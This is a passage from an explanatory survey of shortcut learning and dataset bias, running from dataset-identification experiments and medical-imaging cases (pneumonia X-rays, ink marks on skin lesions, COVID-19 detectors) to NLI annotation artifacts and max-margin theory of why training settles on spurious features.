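To measure how much these differences hurt performance, they then trained the same type of car detector on each of six datasets and tested each one on all six. The scores below are average precision, which reaches 100 when a detector ranks every real car above everything else.

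| Training dataset | Score on its own test set | Mean score on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 69.8 | 51.9 |
| LabelMe | 67.6 | 52.3 |
| PASCAL | 62.1 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet | 60.7 | 49.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 100 | 22.2 |
| MSRC | 74.3 | 33.4 |
| Average | 72.4 | 44.8 |

Some test sets are easier than others, which distorts individual rows. The averages are fairer because each test set counts equally in both columns. The detector that scored perfectly on its own held-out images did worst on the other test sets.

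Extra training data from a different dataset was a poor substitute for more data from the dataset used for testing. Torralba and Efros estimated that one LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars for training a detector tested on PASCAL. A modest improvement that needed ten times PASCAL's 1,250 cars would therefore take about 50,000 LabelMe cars instead.

These experiments compare datasets with each other. Torralba and Efros note that measuring a dataset's bias directly would require comparing it with the visual world, but any sample of the visual world is another dataset that may be biased.

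Researchers spent the following decade building much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing test on three of them: YFCC, from the photo site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, from the wider web. After training on a million images from each, a modern network named the right dataset for 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

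Liu and He also ran a control in which the three "datasets" were random samples from YFCC. A network could memorise small training sets perfectly, but it scored about 33% on new images, which is chance. The 84.7% accuracy on the real datasets therefore reflects consistent differences between them. These differences also affected models trained without labels. When Liu and He trained one on each of six datasets, each model had a lower loss on its own dataset than the other five did.

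The differences themselves are less clear. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. It was still 68.4% when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the networks used more than low-level traces such as those left by compression. But a network with only 7,000 weights had scored 72.4%, far above the human average, which is odd if the task depends on understanding what the pictures show.

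*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) argues that the networks mostly detect each image's original size. The typical image size differs among the three datasets, and shrinking an image to a standard size leaves traces that depend on its original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels square, a size common in DataComp. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a size common in CC, the networks chose CC most often, for about half of the textures.

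They also grouped the images by the features of DINOv2, an image network that is less sensitive to such traces. They concluded that the three datasets show much the same things, because the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

The textures are good evidence that image size matters, but the grouping result doesn't show that other differences matter little. Grouping separates images by whatever varies most, such as whether they show animals or buildings, and may miss smaller but consistent differences between datasets. A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features identified the right dataset 67% of the time. The networks were also still 68% to 72% accurate after an extra resizing step designed to weaken the size traces, though it did not remove them completely. Whether the networks use image size or other differences may matter little to a developer who pools data from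 several sources, because a model can use either as a shortcut if the sources have different proportions of each label.

### Traces of the camera and the file

An *image encoder* is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, which other software uses to classify or search images. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether those numbers reveal how someone took or saved a picture. They left 47 existing encoders unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the output of each.

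Traces of an image's compression and camera were clearest in the output of encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP. Their output could be used to identify an image's JPEG compression setting, out of six, with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. To test for the camera's manufacturer, the researchers hid the central 95% of each image so that the subject could not reveal it. All the caption-trained encoders still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine manufacturers.

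These traces do little harm unless they correlate with the labels. Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by finding the most similar training images. When every training image had a different compression setting from the test image, accuracy usually fell only slightly. It fell much further for the sensitive encoders when images of the wrong classes shared the test image's setting and those of the right class did not.

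The researchers found a similar effect with real cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes with a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture of each pair to search for the other. An encoder's success rate could drop from nearly perfect to below 85% when all the incorrect images in the search came from the same type of camera as the query.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trace this sensitivity back to correlations in the training data. In a web collection of captioned images, for example, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, they assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then trained networks on versions of ImageNet in which progressively more images had their category's setting and the rest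 had a random one.

As that share rose, the networks' output revealed more about the images' compression, and also about their resizing and the camera used, neither of which the researchers had manipulated. Accuracy on the original test images eventually fell, but accuracy rose on test images that the researchers had compressed in the same way as the training set. A developer whose only held-out images were compressed that way would have concluded that the networks were improving.

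With no correlation, the output predicted compression with close to chance accuracy, which was lower than after training on the original ImageNet. This suggests that ImageNet's natural correlation also has an effect, though a weak one.

### How collection creates a shortcut

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those that the collection process creates. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so even a perfect sample of bird photographs would link the type of bird to the background. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and bird comes from the collection process, and better sampling would remove it.

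People who collect datasets can create such links without noticing. Torralba and Efros found that an image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. People who label images may also use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn", so a label can partly reflect who assigned it. Datasets also need examples without the object. Nearly every picture of a boat contains water, so training won't push a model to distinguish the two unless the dataset also includes pictures of water without boats.

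In medical data, different sites often use different instruments. Suppose a cancer hospital and a screening clinic each supply 1,000 pictures of skin lesions. The hospital's camera produces larger images, and 600 of the hospital's lesions are malignant, compared with 50 of the clinic's. Within each site, image size does not help predict cancer. In the pooled data, the rule "large images are malignant" has an error rate of 22.5%, compared with 32.5% for calling every lesion benign. A held-out set from the same two sites would also show this improvement, but the rule would be useless at a third site where every image is the same size.

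The best-known story about this problem is probably a legend. In the usual version, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network seems to work, but then someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. The details, including the weather, vary between tellings. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin said the story came from him. By his account, he suggested from the audience at a meeting in Los Angeles around the early 1960s that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story, found no documented experiment behind them, and concluded that the failure probably never happened.

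### Auditing the data before training

A developer can look for such links before training any model for the task. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a method for this called G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It gives two scores to every recorded attribute of the data, such as the patient's age or the year of the image:

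- *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label. In the two-site example, knowing the image size removes 0.28 of the 0.91 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis.
- *Detectability* is how well a model can infer the attribute from the data itself, here the pixels.

To be a likely shortcut for an image model, an attribute must have utility, so that using it reduces the training loss, and it must leave a trace in the pixels, so that the model can use it.

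Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign in ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
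| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three highest-ranked attributes describe the image rather than the patient. Drenkow and colleagues suggest these attributes are proxies for the camera type or the clinic. They had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but the original height and width remained highly detectable.

The utility scores look small, so the researchers used an artificial attribute with adjustable utility to estimate how much a shortcut of that strength could lower a model's performance. In the worst case, AUC fell by about 0.2. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5.) This is only an estimate of risk, since the audit doesn't show that any particular model relies on the year or the image size.

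Some evidence suggests that the scores identify real risks. For *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, researchers inserted artificial marks into medical images and trained hundreds of models on them. The screening reliably found the marks that biased the models, including nearly invisible ones.

Drenkow and colleagues also audited hospital records. In doctors' notes, the clinical specialty was more informative about two of three kinds of stigmatising language than the patient's race or sex. In intensive-care data used to predict deaths, one of the most detectable attributes was whether the patient's temperature was missing.

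G-AUDIT can only score recorded attributes, and a low score doesn't mean that a model will work equally well for everyone. Skin colour has a utility of zero in ISIC 2019 because it gives no information about the diagnosis there, but its utility would still be zero even if the collection had too few patients with dark skin to train a model that works for them.

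## From 2016: Shortcuts found in trained models

An audit can reveal a shortcut in a dataset, but finding out whether a model uses it requires testing the trained model. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow in the picture. The researchers showed 27 students its answers for ten new photographs, eight of which were right, and ten of the students said they trusted the classifier. Only three still did after seeing which parts of each picture had determined the answer.

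The researchers planted the shortcut in the husky example to test their method of explaining a model's answers, though people often cite it as an accidental discovery. The cases below involve shortcuts that nobody planted.

### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on both the NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources.

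On Mount Sinai's held-out images alone, however, the same network's AUC was 0.805, and on the NIH's it was 0.733. The pooled score could be higher than both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the pooled test set, there is a roughly 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image orders all of these pairs correctly. In about 25% of pairs, both images come from the same place, and the rule is right in half of them by chance. That gives an AUC of about 0.86 using only the source of each image. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and measured 0.861.

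The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left and right, and its style varies between hospitals, so it could help identify the source. But the token was not essential, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

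This showed that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each set and tested it on held-out images from the two hospitals and on images from Indiana, which had supplied no training data.

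| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Held-out AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, the held-out and Indiana scores were almost equal. As the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score tended to fall. A developer choosing among the five networks by held-out AUC would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise and the ranking there is uncertain. But the gap between the held-out and Indiana scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

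The original pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below its 0.931 on held-out data. Networks trained on only the NIH or Mount Sinai data scored lower still in Indiana, at 0.725 and 0.756 respectively. Pooling the data may therefore have helped, even though it made the held-out score misleading.

Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another network classified Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by whether they came from the wards or the emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

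### Ink on skin lesions

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink before removing it. Winkler, Fink and Toberer (2019), in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested how the ink affected a melanoma-detection network that was already certified in Europe as a medical device. They used 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas.

On images without ink, the network detected 95.7% of the melanomas and correctly classified 84.1% of the benign moles. On images with ink, it detected every melanoma but correctly classified only 45.8% of the benign moles. Cropping out the ink raised this figure to 97.2%. Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the output also highlighted the ink.

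Comparing the same lesions with and without ink is a stronger design than comparing two hospitals, which differ in many ways, because the extra false alarms can be attributed to the ink. The comparison can't show why the network learned to respond to ink. The likely reason is that doctors mark suspicious moles more often than harmless ones, so ink was more common in training images of melanoma. If so, using the ink would have improved the network's score on held-out images from the same clinics.

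Winkler, Sies and Fink later found that scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras print on an image, could also cause misclassifications. Four of the scale bars they added reduced the share of benign moles classified correctly to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means that the network flagged every benign mole as a melanoma.

### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several groups reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks using the same method and kind of data. The positive examples were 408 images that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly, as the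 background does in the version of the cow and camel example where both cues are always right.

The networks did well on held-out images from these collections, but lost half their predictive performance on a second dataset, from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts in the Valencia data, because the positives and negatives came from the same region. But networks trained on it also did well on held-out Valencia images and poorly on the first dataset.

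The performance gap remained when the researchers tested two other explanations. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts, showed the same drop in performance. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently, since some Valencia patients had a positive laboratory test but no visible signs on the X-ray. Counting only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap.

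To find out which features the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left–right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. Because such maps are only suggestive, the researchers also edited the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive X-ray's marker and fell for the other. The change was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, probably because patients in the two collections had different postures.

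These edits show that the markers and the posture affected the output, but not how much of the accuracy depended on them. A test at another hospital can't measure that either, because some shortcuts also work there. The difference in posture also appeared in the Valencia data. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, which would help them if the same sex had more COVID-19 cases in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the drop in performance at the new hospitals and the shortcuts that could still have worked there.

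*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. It found no such difference in three collections curated by medical professionals, including BIMCV. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Valencia positives from BIMCV and combined them with negatives from a separate collection. A collection without these two shortcuts may therefore still produce other shortcuts when a developer combines it with a second collection.

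### Predicting mutations from tissue slides

The hospital and the ink are shortcuts unrelated to the disease, but a shortcut can also be a real medical finding that happens to accompany the one the model should detect.

Many groups have trained networks to predict a tumour's mutations and other molecular markers from microscope images of stained tissue, which would be faster and cheaper than molecular testing. In March 2026, a team led by Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas at the University of Warwick published a study of such models in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. It covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

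For some markers, the models scored just over 80%, while the tumour's grade alone gave about 75%, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Pathologists already record grade, which describes how abnormal the cells look, so in these cases the models added little to what they knew.

Other molecular markers can act as shortcuts. In colorectal cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. A model can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by detecting the effects of MSI. This matters because the two require different drugs.

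The researchers looked for such shortcuts by scoring the models separately on patients who shared a grade or another marker. If every tumour in a group has the same recorded grade, that grade can't help rank them, just as the hospital couldn't help when Zech and colleagues scored the NIH images alone. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* reports that one model, which predicted TP53 gene mutations in endometrial cancer, had an AUC of 0.83 across all patients and 0.77 among those with high-grade tumours. In a second collection of patients, where grade and mutation were related differently, its AUC was 0.61 overall and 0.53 for high-grade tumours.

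Another TP53 model had an AUC of 0.70 for high-grade tumours in the first collection and 0.36 in the second, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to TP53 mutations being more common in high-grade tumours in the first collection and less common in the second. That can't be the whole explanation, because all the tumours in this comparison were high-grade, but it could contribute if some looked more abnormal than others.

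A model can score lower within a group without using a shortcut. For example, a mutation might leave fainter traces in high-grade tumours, in which case a model that used only those traces would also do worse on them. One reviewer objected that differences between patient populations might explain some of the results. The researchers agreed that the associations vary between populations, but argued that this makes a model that depends on them unreliable. They also found similar drops with several types of model, so the problem isn't specific to one design.

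The images may still contain molecular information. An AUC of 0.77 among tumours of similar grade is well above chance, and *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a 2026 review of 110 studies, concludes that routine tissue images do. But the overall score doesn't show how much of a model's success comes from the marker itself.

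### Texture and shape

The wildlife experiment by Beery and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of scenery, lighting and camera, because all three changed at the new locations. Later experiments on image networks changed one property at a time, and the best known is about texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Robert Geirhos, Patricia Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify images by shape or by texture. It used software to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. One of the networks tested was ResNet-50, which classifies about 76% of ImageNet's held-out images correctly. When ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the texture 78% of the time. People chose the shape 96% of the time.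 A ResNet-50 trained on images with randomly altered textures chose the shape 81% of the time, so the network's design did not make the preference for texture inevitable.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "textures" in the combined images also contained colours and pieces of outline. The texture filled the background as well as the object, which increased the amount of texture in the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

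Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

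| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy when images lacked local shape than when they lacked texture. The same architecture did much better with modern training, and CLIP, which was trained on captions, came close to the human results. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

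But the manipulations differed in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Part of the difference between 28% and 80% may therefore come from how much each manipulation removed. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, which could themselves lower a network's accuracy. The comparison with people avoids some of these problems because people and networks saw the same images. With texture weakened, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, so the network did depend on texture more than people did.

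The two experiments also measure different things: which cue prevails when they conflict, and how much accuracy the network loses without one of them. Suppose a network gives texture slightly more weight than shape, and either cue is enough to identify most objects. The network will classify by texture nearly every time the cues conflict, but it can still identify most objects by shape if we remove the texture. A network could therefore classify by texture 78% of the time in the first experiment and still keep 80% of its accuracy in the second.

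In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, a team led by Biyu He of New York University tested whether global shape alone is enough to recognize an object. According to Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, the team altered the global shape, internal parts and texture of objects separately, then tested people and more than 200 networks on the altered objects. The networks did worse than people whenever global shape was the only cue. This is evidence that networks use global shape less well than people do, but it doesn't show that they rely on texture in ordinary photographs. They could be relying on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues propose.

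All three experiments are consistent with networks relying more than people do on small-scale detail, whether we call that detail texture or local shape. Whether this is a shortcut depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images were the most sensitive to losing texture, which is unsurprising because texture may well be an intended feature for categories such as fields and residential areas.

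### Answering without the premise

Researchers found similar problems in language models. In *natural language inference*, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To create SNLI, a large Stanford dataset for this task, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

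In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier was right on 67% of SNLI's test examples, compared with about 34% for always giving the most common answer. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had used some words more often for one kind than for another. "Nobody" was a sign of contradiction, for example, because an easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is doing what it describes. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were signs that the premise implied the hypothesis.

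As with the network that recognised hospitals, showing that a dataset permits a shortcut doesn't prove that full models use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore scored three existing models that read both sentences separately on the test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell from about 86% on the full test set to about 73% on these examples. Some of these examples may have been harder for other reasons, so the drop is only a rough measure of the shortcut's effect. The models still scored well above chance, so they must have used the premise to some extent.

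*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), by Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen, tested a shortcut that uses both sentences, which is to assume that the premise implies the hypothesis whenever it contains all of the hypothesis's words. In MultiNLI, another large dataset, the researchers found 2,158 training examples where this rule gave the right answer and only 261 where it gave the wrong one. A model that followed it would therefore lose very little accuracy on a held-out set.

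"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (2019) introduced HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, but the premise implies it in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced". The paper tested four models, including BERT, an early pretrained language model that scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the premise implied the hypothesis. When it did not, they were right less than 10% of the time on most types of sentence, although guessing would have given 50%.

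Accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences was nearly perfect for one half and near zero for the other, which is what we would expect from a model that follows the word-overlap rule. If the sentences had all just been too difficult, accuracy would not have differed so much between the two halves.

### How the shortcuts came to light

The ordinary held-out score revealed none of these shortcuts, and in the experiment on pneumonia prevalence it improved as the shortcut became more useful. Most of the evidence came from testing models on data from a new source, such as Indiana or the new camera locations, or from deliberately changing the input, such as by adding ink or swapping a marker.

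The Warwick team and Gururangan and colleagues also learned from the original test sets by scoring some of the examples separately. This works only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer or no answer on some examples. In the first COVID-19 dataset, the source and the label never disagreed, so no subset of the held-out images could have shown whether a model had learned to recognize the disease or the source.

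## From 2018: Why training settles on the shortcut

A shortcut can lower the training loss when the intended feature is unreliable. This is enough to explain the pneumonia networks, because the signs of disease in an X-ray are often ambiguous. It doesn't explain why a network would use a shortcut when the intended feature already classifies every training example correctly. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this harder case. Most concern why training produces one model rather than another that fits the data equally well.

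### When the intended feature is noisy

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the intended feature is y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious feature is y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. On the source, the most accurate rule weights each feature by one over its noise variance, so the spurious feature gets a quarter of the intended feature's weight. This rule is wrong 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.9% for the intended feature alone. If the spurious correlation reverses on the target, the rule's error rises to 25.1%.

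Nagarajan and colleagues use a similar example to show that the best rule on the source stops using the spurious feature as the noise in the intended feature shrinks to zero.

In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Hongmin Li (2026) derives an exact threshold for shortcut learning with two yes-or-no cues, such as shape and background. Li measures each cue by its correlation with the label, which is the share of examples where the cue is right minus the share where it is wrong. In the cow and camel example, this is 0.8 for shape and 0.9 for background. Li proves that logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, follows the spurious cue alone whenever that cue's training correlation is higher. The proof assumes a *ridge penalty*, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss.

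The harm from relying on a spurious cue depends on the target data. In one of Li's simulations, the intended cue has a correlation of 0.55 with the label everywhere, so a rule that uses it always has an error of 22.5%. The spurious cue has a correlation of 0.80 in the training data, where a rule that uses it has an error of 10%. On a target where the spurious correlation is 0.70, the spurious rule is still better, with an error of 15%. Where the correlation is −0.30, its error is 65%.

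### The largest margin

When the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, many classifiers make no training errors, and which one is learned depends on the training method. The best-understood case is a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of a weighted sum. An example's *score* is that sum times its label y, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), falls as the score rises but never reaches zero.

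*Gradient descent* changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, doubling those weights doubles every score and lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, although only their direction affects the answers.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this direction approaches the one with the largest *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. After t steps the weights are

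w(t) = ŵ · ln t + r(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1, and r(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset.

This happens because some examples affect the next step much more than others. Once an example has a high score, its effect is proportional to about e^(−score), so an example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times the effect of one with a score of 20. The examples nearest the boundary therefore end up determining the direction almost entirely.

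Gradient descent approaches the largest-margin direction slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from that direction falls only in proportion to 1/ln t. According to Zhao, late training mostly lengthens the weight vector while slowly rotating it. The result is specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that other methods, such as the widely used Adam, tend to reach different solutions.

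In the simplest dataset, a large margin protects against shortcuts. Let the intended feature equal the label y, and let the spurious feature equal +By in most examples and −By in the rest, where B is a fixed number. The data then consist of four distinct points, and the largest-margin classifier gives the spurious feature a weight of zero, no matter how rare the −By examples are.

### Tasks that should be easy

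Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to know why models still learn shortcuts in tasks where the known explanations don't apply. To find out, they defined a class of easy tasks by five constraints, each of which rules out a different cause of failure.

| Constraint | Cause of failure it rules out |
|---|---|
| The intended feature always determines the label | The spurious feature adds information that the intended one lacks |
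| The intended feature has the same distribution on source and target | Target examples are harder, for example because something hides part of the animal |
| Given the label, the two features are independent | The features have a fixed relationship in training that breaks on the target |
| In training, the spurious feature has only two values, +B and −B | Many weak spurious features add up to a strong one |
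| The input lists the two features separately | One input number mixes both features |

The researchers also built tasks that break some of these constraints. In one, they added a second channel to MNIST's digits and made each of its pixels match the label only 55% or 60% of the time. Even at 55%, adding up the channel's 784 pixels gives the right label for about 99.7% of images. A network trained on these images had zero accuracy on test images where every pixel in that channel matched the wrong label.

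In another experiment, they drew a line in one colour channel of every CIFAR10 image, regardless of the label, and made the line brighter in the test images. Accuracy fell by at least 27 points. The channel also contained a faint copy of the picture, so the network could not use the picture there without also responding to the line. When they removed the copy, changing the line's brightness no longer affected accuracy.

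### Geometric skew

Even when all five constraints hold, the largest-margin classifier can use the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to the difficulty of separating real images. An example close to the boundary reaches a score of 1 only if the weights are large. As they added training images from MNIST and CIFAR10, the weight vector needed to separate the images grew longer. They suspect that larger samples contain more unusual images, but they treat the growth as an observed fact.

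In the training set, the spurious feature points to the right label for a majority of examples and to the wrong one for a minority. A classifier that uses only the intended feature needs weights large enough for the hardest example in either group. If a classifier also uses the spurious feature, that feature helps it classify the majority, so the intended feature needs only enough weight to classify the minority. Because the minority is small, it contains few hard examples, and the second classifier can have smaller weights. The largest-margin solution therefore uses the spurious feature. The researchers call this difference between the groups a *geometric skew*.

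In a small example, the intended feature is y in 95% of photographs and 0.1y in the other 5%, where something partly hides the animal. The spurious feature is +y in 990 of the 1,000 training photographs and −y in the other ten. There is a 60% chance that none of those ten animals is partly hidden. If so, the intended feature alone would need a weight of 10 to give every photograph a score of at least 1. The largest-margin classifier instead gives the intended feature a weight of 1.8 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.8.

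This classifier classifies all 1,000 training photographs correctly, but it misclassifies every partly hidden animal whose spurious feature misleads. Such animals make up 0.05% of the source, or about five in a held-out set of 10,000. If the spurious feature always misleads on the target, the classifier's error there is 5%.

For B = 1, the general result bounds the weight on the spurious feature in terms of a ratio k. The ratio is the length of the weight vector needed to classify the minority alone, divided by the length needed for the whole training set, with both using only the intended feature. The spurious weight is between about 1 − 2√k and 1/k − 1. As the minority shrinks, k approaches zero and the spurious weight rises to about 1 or more. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a score by at least about 2, enough to turn a score of 1 into an error. When the groups are equally hard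 to separate, k is 1 and the spurious weight must be zero.

To test this on images, the researchers divided MNIST's digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and converted each image into 50,000 random features, which made the classes linearly separable. They then added one spurious number, +100 or −100. The more closely this number matched the label in training, the less accurate the largest-margin classifier was when they reversed the relationship.

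They found the same effect in records of people's weight and habits. A linear classifier trained to separate lower from higher levels of obesity made no errors on the test set, and it made little use of whether people travelled by public transport. They then chose a biased training sample in which that feature matched the label for 581 people and didn't match it for ten. A classifier trained on this sample was right for 99.5% of the test subjects for whom the feature matched the label, but only 57.2% of the others.

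The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but in experiments neural networks fail in similar ways on similar data. In one experiment, lines drawn across CIFAR10 images had a colour pattern that matched the class in half of the training examples. When the pattern no longer matched the class, a network's accuracy fell by at least 10 points. The network's weights also had to move further from their starting values to fit more images, which is the closest available equivalent of the growing weight vector.

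### Statistical skew

The four-point dataset has no geometric skew because the intended feature separates both groups equally well. But gradient descent would need infinitely many steps to reach the largest-margin solution, and a real training run stops before then.

Let the spurious feature be +2y with probability 0.9 and −2y otherwise. When the weights are zero, every example scores zero, so all examples count equally in the first step. That step adds η/2 times the average of y times the feature to each feature's weight, where η is the step size. The average is 1 for the intended feature and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 for the spurious one, so their weights after the first step are 0.5η and 0.8η.

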